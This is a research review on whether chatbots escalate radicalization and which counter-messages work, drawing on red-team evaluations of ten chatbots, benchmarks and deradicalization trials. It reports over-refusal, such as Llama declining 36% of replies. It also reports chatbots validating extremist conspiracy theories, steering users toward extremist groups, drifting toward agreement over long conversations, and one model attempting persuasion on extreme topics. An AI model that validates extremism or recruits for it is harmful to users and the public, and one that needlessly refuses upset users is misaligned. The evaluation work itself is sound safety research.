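Dukić and colleagues tested that situation in a July 2026 study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism. The study covered ten AI systems and three ideologies: antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. For each ideology, analysts played a curious user with no extremist views, a user who already held such views, and a user who wanted to act on them. Two analysts separately tested every combination of system, ideology and user type, which produced 180 conversations and 1,800 replies.

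The analysts opened every conversation with two standard messages, then followed a loose script or improvised. They rated each reply from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk). They called a reply higher-risk if it scored 4 or more, meaning that it at least clearly reinforced a harmful belief or hostility.

| System | Type | Mean risk | Higher-risk replies out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab.ai) | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
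| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 | General | 1.9 | 14 |
| Llama (through Meta AI) | General | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | General | 1.4 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | General | 1.3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 1.1 | 0 |

Arya belongs to Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and it often added extremist ideas that the user had not mentioned. The nine mainstream systems gave 1,620 replies, of which 54 (one in 30) were higher-risk. These mostly confirmed conspiracy theories or urged political action. No system encouraged violence, and even Arya argued against it. However, nine mainstream replies were vague or permissive about violence when the user was considering action.

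Nine mainstream replies pointed the user towards a fringe or extremist group, or suggested founding one. Eight of them came in conversations about misogyny. An ordinary chatbot can therefore help someone move from sympathy with a group to contact with it without a recruiter's involvement, although it rarely did so here.

The mainstream systems' average risk score rose from 1.6 in the first reply to 2.1 in the tenth. Nomi's rose by 1.5 points and Replika's by 0.8, which together account for about half of the overall increase. Claude's did not rise, and it was the only system that consistently de-escalated. It also responded to the direction of the whole conversation instead of to each message separately.

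The analysts may have caused some of the increase. They improvised more as conversations went on, and they were told to press a model where they noticed it validating harmful ideas, so a model that gave one weak answer would face harder questions afterwards. Researchers would have to ask every model the same sequence of questions to separate the model's drift from the analyst's pressure.

As a group, companions gave higher-risk replies 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.9% for general-purpose models. But Nomi produced two-thirds of the companions' higher-risk replies, and Character.ai had a lower average risk than Gemini or Llama. The researchers had also given the companions loyal, edgy and non-judgemental characters, which may have made them more agreeable. Users can choose similar characters, so the result is still relevant, but it may not hold for companions with other personalities.

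The systems were no more careful with users who were closer to acting. The mainstream systems' average risk score was 1.8 for the curious user, 1.6 for the committed user and 1.7 for the user who wanted to act.

### Who decides what counts as escalation

The Christchurch Call Foundation's Elevate benchmark, which Rice described to Jankowicz in November 2026, covers 11 chatbots and separates two kinds of conversation. In some, a user looks for information, and the chatbot has to recognize when not to answer fully. In others, a user expresses a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid escalating it ideologically. It makes sense to score these separately because a model that spots forbidden requests could still respond badly to grievances.

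Windeler and Rice explain that the scenarios come from research on real extremists and are checked for realism by a panel that includes people who help others leave violent extremism. Human experts also judge the conversations, so the scores do not depend on an AI judge alone.

Elevate decides by a majority of its judges, so a conversation that two out of five experts considered dangerous would pass, just like one that worried nobody. A majority rule is reasonable for a pass mark, but publishing how the judges split would give readers more information about borderline replies. Many conversations with humiliated users are likely to be borderline, because sympathy for their anger is often appropriate.

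### What simulated users can show

Most of these tests use a simulated user, a language model that plays a person described in a written profile. It can hold thousands of conversations without putting anyone at risk, and researchers can test every chatbot with the same character.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used this method to test whether chatbots treat vulnerable people differently. They ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users, some with one of five conditions or vulnerabilities, such as depression, psychosis or insecure attachment, and others who were healthy but wanted the same kinds of things from the chatbot. The chatbots behaved more worryingly with the vulnerable users, and their behaviour got worse as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best and Grok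 4 did worst among the models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

This is the closest precedent for a test of significance loss, but the simulated vulnerable and healthy users differed in many ways. A simulated user with mania is confident, urgent and sleepless, and any of these traits could have affected the chatbot. The simulated users also had instructions to provoke failures, so the failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

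Twenty-seven clinicians rated the conversations' realism at 4.15 out of 5 on average and considered only 1% of the exchanges clearly artificial. But a simulated user who writes like a humiliated man may not behave like one. A real person may get bored, resent advice or log off. Scores can also depend on which models play the user and the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score for concerning behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 1.02 when Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5 itself, filled both roles and 1.9 when GPT-5 did.

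In all these tests, the simulated user serves to draw out the chatbot's behaviour. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, from September 2026, instead measured how the simulated person changed. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, played 3,309 characters based on real respondents to an American survey. Over 30 turns, a second copy tried to make each character more extreme about a belief. In the control conversations, the second copy discussed the belief neutrally.

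Most of the beliefs were about everyday topics, such as the benefits of time outdoors or whether mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Characters under pressure said they would give more time and money to the belief and were more willing to go to war for it than those in the control conversations. Support for violent protest at first fell in both groups, and a small difference between them appeared only after about ten turns.

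A person who became more ready for war over mountains and beaches would be very unusual. The model may have just gone along with the other speaker, as chatbots often do. The researchers counter that related beliefs also became more extreme while an unrelated one hardly moved. This makes a general drift towards higher answers unlikely, but a model that plays a consistent character well would produce the same pattern.

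The study is useful evidence about AI agents that act for people, since someone might manipulate such an agent into spending its owner's money. It can also suggest hypotheses, for example that building on an existing belief works better than introducing a new one. It cannot show how many people would change, or whether humiliation makes them more susceptible, because its characters could not lose a reputation, disappoint a family or go to prison.

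### A test that varies only the loss

Researchers still need a test that shows whether telling a chatbot about a humiliation makes it more likely to escalate. They could create pairs of simulated users who differ only in the loss they describe. Suppose both are 35-year-old men with the same mild complaint about politics. One lost his job because a fire closed the factory. The other's manager dismissed him in front of his colleagues, who laughed. Both have lost their income and routine, so if the chatbot escalated more often with the second man, his humiliation would be the likely reason. Other pairs would cover different ages, sexes, politics and kinds of loss, including romantic rejection.

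Neither man would blame an ethnic or religious group or mention violence. Any extremist interpretation would then have to come from the chatbot.

The model playing the user could bias the comparison by writing angrier messages whenever its character had suffered a humiliation. The chatbot might then be responding to the anger rather than the loss. Researchers could avoid this by writing all the user's messages in advance, but those messages wouldn't respond to what the chatbot wrote. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses the same simulator for every chatbot and sets the simulator's aims for particular turns, but lets it adapt its wording to the chatbot's replies. Running some pairs with fixed messages and others with adaptive ones would show how much the simulator contributes to the result.

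Conversations should last about 20 exchanges, twice as many as in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study. In pilot tests for *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), which concerned suicide risk, most conversations settled into a pattern after about 15 exchanges. Grievances may take longer to develop, so researchers should run their own pilots.

A test of memory would have each user return for a second conversation and repeat the political complaint without mentioning the job, with the chatbot's memory switched on for half of the users. If the chatbot escalated more with the humiliated men when memory was on, it would be using the loss from the first conversation. With memory off, the chatbot would have no information to distinguish the two men in the second conversation, so any difference beyond chance would reveal a fault in the test.

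Researchers would have to test the apps that people use. Most automated tests send messages through an API, a connection for software developers that may lack the app's memory and other features. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the app and the API in 56 conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 and found large differences in behaviour. Research assistants copied the messages into the app by hand, which would be impractical for thousands of conversations. Companies would have to run a test that large themselves or give outside researchers automated access to the app.

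Experts on violent extremism should score the transcripts without knowing which chatbot wrote them or which version of the user it was talking to. Descriptions of the humiliation would reveal the version, so the researchers would replace every description of the job loss with the same neutral phrase. Several experts should score each conversation because their ratings can differ. In Weilnhammer's study, the correlation between two clinicians' ratings of the same exchanges was only 0.41.

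A chatbot could avoid escalation by refusing to talk to anyone who seemed upset. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study, Llama changed the subject or declined to continue in 36% of its replies, and Replika once answered a remark about the war in Gaza by thanking the user for a pair of jeans. The test should therefore also include users who are hurt but have no political complaint. With these users, the chatbot fails if it refuses to discuss their humiliation or treats them as potential extremists. If there were no such failures in 300 conversations, the true failure rate would probably be below 1%.

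### How many conversations it would take

Suppose a chatbot gives at least one high-risk reply in 3% of conversations with men who lost their jobs in the fire, and in 6% of conversations with the humiliated men. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, the number of conversations needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ (0.06 − 0.03)² ≈ 745

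The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket reflects how much the two rates would vary by chance, and the last is the difference between them. With 745 conversations in each group, researchers would expect about 22 high-risk conversations in one and 45 in the other. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 3% versus 4%, would take about 5,300 conversations per group.

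Existing tests are much smaller. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots reinforce users' attachment to them, has 800 transcripts, only 100 for each of eight models. If researchers split 100 conversations between humiliated users and others, they would have at best about one chance in ten of detecting a rise from 3% to 6%.

The calculation counts conversations rather than replies because the replies within a conversation are not independent. Once a chatbot has agreed that a hidden group controls the economy, its next reply is likely to build on that. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study, 39% of replies that validated a user uncritically were followed by another such reply, although only about 20% of all mainstream replies were of this kind. Some of this repetition is because Nomi and Replika validated users so often, but ten replies from one conversation still provide less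 information than ten separate conversations. The loss also varies only between users, so a longer conversation does not add another humiliated user to the comparison.

A rate per reply can also mislead readers about what users experience. One in 30 of the mainstream systems' replies was higher-risk, but between 6% and 31% of their conversations contained at least one such reply. The systems gave 54 higher-risk replies across 162 conversations. Nomi's 22 must have occurred in at least three of its 18 conversations and could have occurred in all of them. Across all the mainstream systems, the same reasoning gives between 10 and 50 conversations with at least one higher-risk reply.

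Good results from a small number of conversations also look more certain than they are. ChatGPT gave no higher-risk replies in 18 conversations, but that result would not be surprising even if 15% of such conversations contained one.

It would be better to write 745 different characters, each in a humiliated and an unhumiliated version, than to test 30 characters 25 times each. When Weilnhammer's team ran the same character with the same chatbot again, the scores were usually similar, with a correlation of 0.75, so repeated tests would mostly show how the chatbot treats those 30 characters.

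The full test, run with memory on and off, would need 2,980 simulated users for each chatbot. Each user would have two conversations, for a total of about 119,000 exchanges. At ten minutes per conversation, an expert would need almost 1,000 hours to read them all once. An AI judge could read all the conversations first. Experts would then check every conversation it flagged and a random sample of the rest, to estimate how many failures the judge had missed.

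### Ethical limits

No experiment should try to persuade real people to support violence. Even a brief effect could endanger other people, and volunteers cannot consent on behalf of potential victims. Secret persuasion is unacceptable even when the topic is not extremism. Kowal and colleagues mention an experiment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView whose researchers did not tell users they were taking part. It raised serious ethical concerns even though it avoided the most dangerous topics.

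Even when an experiment uses a harmless cause, volunteers who have recently suffered a humiliation need extra protection, because an appeal to that experience may hurt them. Researchers should tell them beforehand that the conversation may bring up the humiliation, let them stop without losing their payment, and have a person available to talk to them if they become distressed. Afterwards, the researchers should explain what the AI was set up to do and correct anything false it said. Some weeks later, they should check for lasting unwanted effects.

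Simulated users avoid most of these problems, but the transcripts can be dangerous. When a test gets a chatbot to recruit, it produces material that extremists could copy or use to train their own model. Researchers should publish their methods and scores, but share the most harmful transcripts only with people who have a good reason to see them. Windeler and Rice offer Elevate's dataset to researchers and professionals who contact them. FAR.AI has published its code, which lets others check the results, as Begmuratov did, but people could also use it to find the most compliant model. Researchers should tell companies about serious failures before publishing them, as FAR.AI did with Google.

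### Will models do it?

The deliberate form of premise 5 is true. In February 2026, a leading company's newest model attempted persuasion on nearly all the extreme topics in FAR.AI's test, and Arya promotes an extremist ideology without special instructions. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost always refused, but a recruiter needs only one capable model that complies. These results describe models from late 2025 and early 2026, and later versions may behave differently.

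The unintended form of this risk exists only in a weaker sense, in that mainstream chatbots sometimes endorse or strengthen an extremist interpretation, and some do it more as a conversation continues. But in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study, most chatbot replies challenged the user, none encouraged violence, and Claude's risk score stayed low throughout. The large differences between chatbots suggest that this drift depends on how companies design and train them, and that companies can prevent much of it.

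These tests mostly used people who raised extremist or conspiratorial ideas themselves. It is unknown how often a chatbot would introduce such ideas to someone who was only hurt and angry, or whether giving it information about that person's humiliation would make this more likely.

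## Which counter-messages work, and which carry over to AI

In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's tests, analysts posed as users who raised extremist ideas, and mainstream chatbots usually challenged them. Because the users weren't real, the tests could not measure whether a challenge changes anyone's mind. Earlier, the international coalition against Islamic State invested heavily in counter-messages such as satire and testimony from former members, but Hamid (2022), in *Mass media and persuasion*, found only weak evidence on whether any of them had the desired effect.

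Researchers have tested several kinds of counter-message in controlled trials. Most participants had no known sympathy for violent groups, and few talked to an AI, so the results may not apply to a humiliated person using a chatbot.

### Five tests

Suppose a man whose manager mocked him in front of his colleagues tells a chatbot that immigrants have ruined his life and that somebody should make them pay. A trial is a good guide to how the chatbot should reply if it passes five tests:

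1. Similar audience: the participants have recently suffered a loss or already sympathize with a violent cause.
2. Similar belief: the message addresses a belief that blames an enemy or justifies violence.
3. Similar outcome: the researchers measure support for violence, willingness to act or conduct.
4. Similar contact: participants converse with an AI that responds to what they write.
5. Lasting effect: the change is still there at least a month later.

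The one-month limit is a judgement call, but the man can return to his grievance every night, so an effect that fades within days would not help him much.

A trial that fails one of these tests may still be informative. A different form of contact might only make the effect larger or smaller. A different audience is a more serious problem because it could reverse the effect. A message that puts most people off a violent group could make the group's sympathizers more loyal.

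### Counter-narratives

A counter-narrative is a message meant to weaken the appeal of an extremist story. *Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 19 studies, 12 of them randomized trials. Most participants were university or high school students.

Few of the studies concerned terrorism, and only two dealt explicitly with right-wing and Islamist extremism. In one of the others, Americans read a newspaper article about successful African Americans. In another, young Israelis learned about Poles who had helped Jews during the Second World War.

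Across the 11 randomized trials with usable data, counter-narratives reduced risk factors such as prejudice and perceived threat by 0.38 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). About 61% of the time, a randomly chosen person who had received a counter-narrative would score lower on these risk factors than a randomly chosen person who had not. Seven weaker studies, which compared the same people before and after a message, found almost no change.

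The effects differed by risk factor. Fear that another group was dangerous fell by 0.60 standard deviations and hostility towards it by 0.36. The feeling that the other group had alien values did not clearly fall. In one study, a related measure rose by a very large 1.68 after participants watched film and television clips of helpful Muslims. But that measure included the statement that most people would think less of a Muslim, and participants' own desire to keep their distance from Muslims fell. The clips may therefore have made them more aware of other people's prejudice without making them more prejudiced themselves.

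Only three studies measured what the review calls intent to act violently, and none found a reduction. The label is misleading because one study asked Americans whether they supported military action in Muslim countries, and the other two asked participants how much they agreed with extremist statements. Carthy and colleagues rightly call this evidence inconclusive.

Speckhard, Shajkovci and colleagues (2017) directed counter-narrative videos at 77 Albanian Facebook accounts that had endorsed or promoted Islamic State material. They could count how people engaged with the videos, but found it difficult to tell whether the videos had influenced anyone. Engagement counts can include both supporters who write angry comments and supporters who are starting to have doubts.

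### Messages against Islamic State

*Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?* (Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues, 2020) tested messages against Islamic State on 886 American Muslims. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read either one of nine messages or a neutral paragraph about political systems. The messages made a social case (the group harms civilians), a political case (its leaders are selfish opportunists) or a religious case (a verse of the Quran condemns killing). Each case had three versions, attributed to the American government, an imam or a defector from the group. Participants then rated statements of support for Islamic State, including whether they would consider joining, from 1 to 7.

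Overall, the messages slightly reduced support (standardized coefficient −0.107, p = 0.043). The political argument worked best, and the religious argument had no significant effect. Only two of the nine messages individually did significantly better than the neutral paragraph. The defector's political message lowered support by 0.79 points, and the imam's social message lowered it by 0.49.

The results also depended on need for closure, the desire for a firm answer. Among people who saw any of five of the nine messages, including all three religious ones, those with a higher need for closure supported Islamic State more, a pattern the control group did not show. Bélanger and colleagues conclude that counter-narratives backfire among the people at greatest risk, and they advise governments not to use them.

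The data don't fully support that advice. The researchers treated people with a high need for closure as the group at risk, but in the control group those people supported Islamic State no more than anyone else. They also measured need for closure with just two statements, about liking a structured life and disliking unpredictable situations. Many people who would never support terrorism would agree with those statements.

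The analysis compares people with high and low need for closure who read the same message. A backfire would mean something slightly different, that the message *raised* support among people with a high need for closure. The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of this effect for the imam's social message. Support was about 0.2 points higher with the message than without it among people one standard deviation above the average need for closure, and about 1.2 points lower among people one standard deviation below. With only about 90 people in each group, chance could easily explain the 0.2-point increase. The evidence of a backfire is stronger for the defector's social message, after which need for closure and support were most closely linked.

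The answers may also be unreliable. Average support was 3.03 on the seven-point scale, surprisingly high for a group known for crucifixions and mass executions, and better-educated participants reported more support. Some members of the online panel may have clicked through the questions without reading them.

The political messages are the most useful for prevention. They directed readers' suspicion at the recruiter by warning that Islamic State lies to its followers and exploits loneliness and insecurity. They showed no significant sign of backfiring, whichever of the three sources they came from.

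### Could a rebuke deepen the loss?

Significance quest theory suggests that harsher messages may backfire. If a movement makes a man feel that he matters, condemning it also attacks the source of his sense of worth. A rebuke from someone he respects could humiliate him again and make him crave significance more, while the movement still offers it.

Bélanger's team instead attributes the backfire to psychological reactance, the hostility people feel when someone threatens their freedom to think or act as they choose. If reactance is the cause, a chatbot should leave users free to reach their own conclusions. If the cause is significance loss, the chatbot should make clear that it is disputing a claim and not the user's worth as a person. The experiment measured neither reactance nor participants' sense of significance, so its results don't establish which explanation is right. None of the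 other trials in this section tested whether a counter-message made people feel that they mattered less.

Some evidence supports letting people reach their own conclusions. Carthy and Sarma (2021), in *Countering terrorist narratives*, randomly assigned 150 students to four groups. According to the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *How feasible is a counter-narrative in preventing radicalisation?*, students read an invented story that justified violence by Hamas. Some then received ready-made arguments against the violence, while others had to produce their own. Producing their own worked better, whatever the students' capacity for reflective thinking. The most reflective students considered the violence more legitimate after reading the ready-made arguments than if they had read no counter-arguments.

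The evidence for this backfire comes from very few people, since the most reflective students were only part of a group of about 40. It also fits awkwardly with the result from the Islamic State messages, where Bélanger's team reported a backfire among people who want a firm answer quickly. Carthy and Sarma found theirs among people who are good at resisting their first answer. Reactance could explain both results, but then we couldn't use it to predict who will react badly.

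In experiments with sycophantic chatbots, people whose chatbot challenged them ended up less extreme or more willing to make amends than people whose chatbot took their side. Criticism from a chatbot may also hurt less because nobody else sees it. So a chatbot can probably disagree with a resentful user without making things worse. But the participants were not attached to a violent movement, and people who are could react more strongly to being challenged.

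### Inoculation

Inoculation means warning people about a manipulative message and showing them a weakened form of it before they meet the real one. It deliberately uses reactance. If the warning works, they resent the recruiter's attempt to manipulate them instead of the attempt to protect them.

In an experiment reported in *The Efficacy of Communicative Inoculation as Counter-Radicalization*, Braddock (2018) had 357 Americans read propaganda from a left-wing or right-wing extremist group, and 266 of them first read a message warning them about it. Those who read the warning scored 35.4 on average for intention to support the group, compared with 45.0 for the rest, a standardized difference of about 0.29. They also found the group less credible (46.8 against 56.5). The effect size is approximate because the reported averages are inconsistent. The averages for the two versions of the warning,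 32.6 and 33.8, are both below the 35.4 given for the two combined.

The two versions of the warning, one from a former extremist and one from a researcher, did not differ significantly in effect. This is mildly encouraging for chatbots, which have no personal experience of extremism to draw on, although both messengers were human. In the published account, *Vaccinating Against Hate* (Braddock, 2019), inoculation lowered the intention to support the group indirectly, by increasing reactance and reducing the group's credibility. Braddock did not randomly assign reactance or credibility, so this explanation is tentative.

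*Active inoculation boosts attitudinal resistance against extremist persuasion techniques* (Saleh, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) tests a 15-minute online game called *Radicalise*. Players act as chief recruiter for an absurd group that wants to blow up the polar ice caps, and learn how recruiters win people's trust and isolate them from their friends. Of 291 British adults, 135 played *Radicalise* and 156 played *Tetris*.

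Afterwards, the *Radicalise* players rated six manipulative WhatsApp messages as more manipulative than the *Tetris* players did, with averages of 6.22 and 5.64 out of 7 (a standardized difference of 0.71). They were also better at recognizing fictional people who might be vulnerable to recruitment (0.81). For comparison, an earlier meta-analysis that the researchers cite found an average inoculation effect of 0.43 across 41 experiments on many topics.

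These effects are large, but the tasks were easier than resisting a recruiter. A man can recognize that a stranger is vulnerable without seeing that he is vulnerable himself. All six WhatsApp messages were manipulative, so we cannot tell whether the game would also make players suspicious of harmless ones. Such suspicion could hurt someone isolated, who may need to trust a new acquaintance. However, players did not become more likely to judge people vulnerable when they were not, which suggests that the game had not simply made them suspicious of everything. Saleh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether players' underlying beliefs changed.

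Another experiment used a short video about misleading techniques, such as hasty generalization, that did not mention Islam or radicalization. The Psychonomic Society's *An ounce of prevention is worth a pound of cure* reports that 591 British residents watched either this video or one about bitcoin and the history of money, then an Islamophobic or radical Islamist video. CREST's *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* reports that those who had seen the video about misleading techniques agreed less with the extremist video and were less willing to share it. The same lesson helped against two opposing ideologies, so a chatbot teaching it might not need to predict which one a user will meet.

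All of these experiments measured the effect in the same session, so they do not show how long the protection lasts. Inoculation also has to come early. If the man already blames immigrants for his humiliation, it is too late to warn him that someone may try to persuade him of this, although a warning could still prepare him for a group that wants him to act on that belief.

### Changing beliefs through conversation

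AI conversations can weaken beliefs that people already hold. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued against it. Participants' belief in the theory fell, and the effect was still present two months later. In a later study, Costello and other colleagues also used AI to correct false beliefs that another AI had just encouraged.

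These are the only trials here that pass the test of similar contact, and the 2024 trial also passes the test of duration. They partly pass the test of similar belief, because conspiracy theories often blame a hidden enemy. But someone who doubts the official account of an event may not hate anybody or connect the theory to a personal humiliation. The researchers also measured belief rather than violence, and talking someone out of a theory may change their conduct as little as talking people into one did.

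A chatbot might change minds by giving people facts or by making them feel understood. Other experiments favour facts, which changed attitudes more than sympathetic questioning did in Hackenburg's experiments and more than validation did in Rathje's.

Rapport could still matter outside an experiment, where users, unlike trial participants, have not agreed to finish the conversation. A user who feels insulted can close the app before reading any evidence.

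Facts are also of limited use when part of the grievance is true. The manager did mock the man, and no evidence will or should convince him otherwise. The chatbot can dispute only the claim that immigrants were responsible. To do that, it has to separate what happened to him from his explanation of it, which is easier in a conversation than in a leaflet.

### Replies fitted to the context

A chatbot could also use information about the user to choose a better counter-argument. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, July 2026) tested this idea with 36 versions of a system based on Llama 2, a 2023 model. The versions replied to 128 abusive comments from political communities on Reddit. Some received only the comment, while others also received earlier messages from the discussion or the commenter's previous posts. The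 researchers also gave some versions further training.

Almost 4,800 people then rated replies from seven versions. In one experiment, raters saw only the abusive comment and the reply. They considered the reply more likely to persuade the commenter if the model had received both the discussion and ten of the commenter's earlier posts. In a second experiment, raters also saw the context, and only the version that had received the discussion without the earlier posts was rated significantly more likely to persuade the commenter than the basic version. Including the earlier posts therefore gave no consistent advantage.

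Four of the six contextual versions did worse than the basic one. The most striking failure was a model that had the same information as one of the best versions but was trained further, partly on ordinary Reddit conversations. About 91% of its replies made no recognizable attempt to moderate the discussion, and about 9% were abusive themselves. Raters also found replies dominated by anger less persuasive than others.

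These ratings are outsiders' guesses about what would persuade someone else. Cima and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a field experiment by Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel that measured how people behaved after receiving AI replies. In that experiment, replies tailored to the context could make users more abusive, while a generic warning reduced later hateful posts. Evidence about behavior should count for more than outsiders' guesses, so the case for tailored counterspeech is weak.

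The replies may have backfired because they were public. A stranger's pointed response to someone's own words can embarrass them in front of other people, whereas a chatbot's reply is private. If embarrassment caused the backfire, the result may not carry over to chatbots, but that wouldn't show that tailoring helps.

### How the trials compare

The table applies the five tests to each kind of message. "Partly" means that the resemblance is real but incomplete.

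| Message | People tested | Outcome | Size of effect | Duration | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-narratives (pooled trials) | Mostly students | Prejudice, perceived threat | 0.38 standard deviations lower | No pooled follow-up | Belief (partly) |
| Counter-narrative videos | 77 Facebook accounts endorsing Islamic State | Engagement | Effect on views unknown | Unknown | Audience, belief |
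| Messages against Islamic State | 886 American Muslims | Support for the group | Slightly lower overall | Same session | Belief, outcome |
| Producing one's own counter-arguments | 150 students | Seeing terrorist violence as legitimate | Better than ready-made arguments | No follow-up reported | Belief, outcome |
| Inoculation message | 357 Americans | Intention to support an extremist group | About 0.29 standard deviations lower | Same survey | Belief, outcome |
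| Inoculation game | 291 British adults | Spotting manipulative messages | 0.71 standard deviations higher | Straight after play | None |
| Inoculation video | 591 British residents | Agreement with extremist videos | Lower | Same session | Belief |
| AI dialogue (2024) | People who believed a conspiracy theory | Belief in it | Lower | Two months | Contact, duration, belief (partly) |
| AI correction (2026) | Undecided Americans whom an AI had just misled | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 19.2 points lower on a 100-point scale | Straight after | Contact, belief (partly) |
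| Contextual counterspeech | Almost 4,800 raters | Guesses about persuasiveness | Mixed | None | None |

Only the Facebook project clearly passes the audience test, and it could not show whether its messages worked. The trials that measured support for violent groups used written messages and had no follow-up, while the longest-lasting result concerns conspiracy theories. No single trial makes a persuasive case for AI counter-messaging, though the best features of each would if combined.

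### What a chatbot could use

The best-supported approach is to correct specific false claims with facts during the conversation. For the man who blames immigrants, the chatbot could acknowledge that his manager treated him badly, then ask what immigrants had to do with it. It could also ask him what evidence would support his explanation. This fits Carthy and Sarma's finding that people respond better to counter-arguments they produce themselves, though that finding needs replication.

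If he mentions a group that has offered to help him get even, the chatbot could explain how such groups exploit loneliness and humiliation. The political messages against Islamic State and the inoculation experiments both support this. But this would be a poor default opening. Very few humiliated people will ever meet a recruiter, and a man who has only described a bad day at work could reasonably take a warning about terrorists as an accusation. Correcting a false claim does little harm if the chatbot has misjudged the user, which is another reason to prefer it.

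The evidence does not support religious lectures, angry replies or searching through a user's history for the most personal argument. It also does not justify avoiding all disagreement, because the backfire results are fragile and a chatbot that simply agrees may strengthen the grievance. We cannot use effect sizes from students and paid volunteers to predict how much a counter-message would reduce the chance that a humiliated user supports violence.

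Chatbots built to prevent extremism are also largely untested, according to *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (Blasiak, 2026). The prevention workers in Blasiak's workshops all agreed that such chatbots should help people reach human support, not replace it. They also warned against passing a chatbot off as a person, because someone who discovers the deception may never seek help again.

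A better trial would recruit people who blamed a recent setback on some group but showed no support for violence. An AI would give them all the same factual corrections. It would add nothing for a randomly chosen third, acknowledge the setback to another third, and mildly criticize the rest for blaming the group. The researchers would measure participants' hostility and sense of significance before the conversation, right after it and two months later. If the criticized participants felt less significant and became more hostile than the others, that would be the first good evidence that a rebuke deepens the loss of significance. If all three sets of participants improved equally, chatbot designers could worry less about tone and more about getting the facts right.

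## Restoring significance without the violent cause

A counter-argument may convince a man that immigrants had nothing to do with his manager's mockery, yet leave him feeling worthless. If significance quest theory is right, he will remain open to the next cause that promises to make him matter. Prevention could instead help him find another way to feel that he matters.

Governments have tried both approaches with detained militants. Kruglanski and his co-authors call programmes explicit if they argue with detainees' beliefs and implicit if they address detainees' needs. In Saudi Arabia, Yemen and Singapore, clerics debated with detainees about what the Quran says on violence. In Iraq, detainees could also see their families every week and share with them the money they earned from work in detention. Helping to support their children gave fathers a way to matter to them, whatever the fathers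 thought about jihad. Most of these programmes have not been independently evaluated.

### The Tamil Tigers

The best-known test of meeting detainees' needs comes from Sri Lanka, where the army defeated the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group, in 2009. The government then sent about 12,000 suspected members to rehabilitation centres. *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (Webber, Chernikova and colleagues, 2018) surveyed some of them. According to Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work*, the programme offered counselling, classes in subjects from mathematics to motor mechanics, and mentoring by successful Tamils, including businesspeople, athletes and film stars. Kruglanski adds that it separated leaders from followers and included art and yoga.

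The researchers compared 490 detainees who received the full programme with 111 who received a minimal version. At the start and end of a year, detainees answered five questions about support for violent extremism and 11 about shame, humiliation and insignificance. Support for violent extremism fell more among those in the full programme. Jugl, Lösel and colleagues (2021) estimated the effect at 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.71) in *Psychosocial Prevention Programs against Radicalization and Extremism*. According to the McCain Institute, detainees also felt less insignificant afterwards, and this was associated with lower support for extremism, as the theory predicts.

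In a second comparison, 179 former detainees who had left the programme were 0.64 standard deviations less extreme than 144 Tamils who had not taken part in the uprising. Participants who kept in touch with other former fighters were more extreme than those who did not.

This result is open to doubt because the researchers did not randomly assign detainees to the two versions of the programme. Those in the minimal version were about four years older on average (29.2 against 25.0), and younger people may adapt faster to losing a war. The age gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is larger than the programme's estimated effect. The full programme also combined so many elements that the comparison cannot show whether mentoring, job training or separation from the leaders made the difference.

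Detainees also had good reason to hide their views. *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka's Post-war 'Rehabilitation' Program*, a critique from the Tamil association Sangam, points out that staff were present during data collection and that the criteria for release were unclear. If both groups hid their views equally, the comparison would still be fair, but those in the full programme had more chance to learn which answers staff wanted. The comparison with other Tamils is harder to defend. Many former detainees had to report regularly to the authorities and received unannounced home visits, so they had more to fear from answering honestly than other Tamils did. That could explain why former detainees appeared less extreme than people who had never fought.

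Many of the detainees were probably never committed militants. Some were forced conscripts, and by the government's count only 1,351 had been leaders or deeply involved in operations. Sangam also cites sources linking two of the study's authors to the rehabilitation scheme, although the paper describes the researchers as unaffiliated with the government.

The programme's human rights record is a more serious problem. According to Sangam, UN investigators identified eight rehabilitation centres where security forces abused detainees. Freedom from Torture's *What does success look like* (2016) quotes the UN's finding of "particularly brutal use of torture" when the authorities detained former Tigers and civilians en masse. A system that tortured people cannot be a model for restoring their dignity, even if some detainees benefited from the classes.

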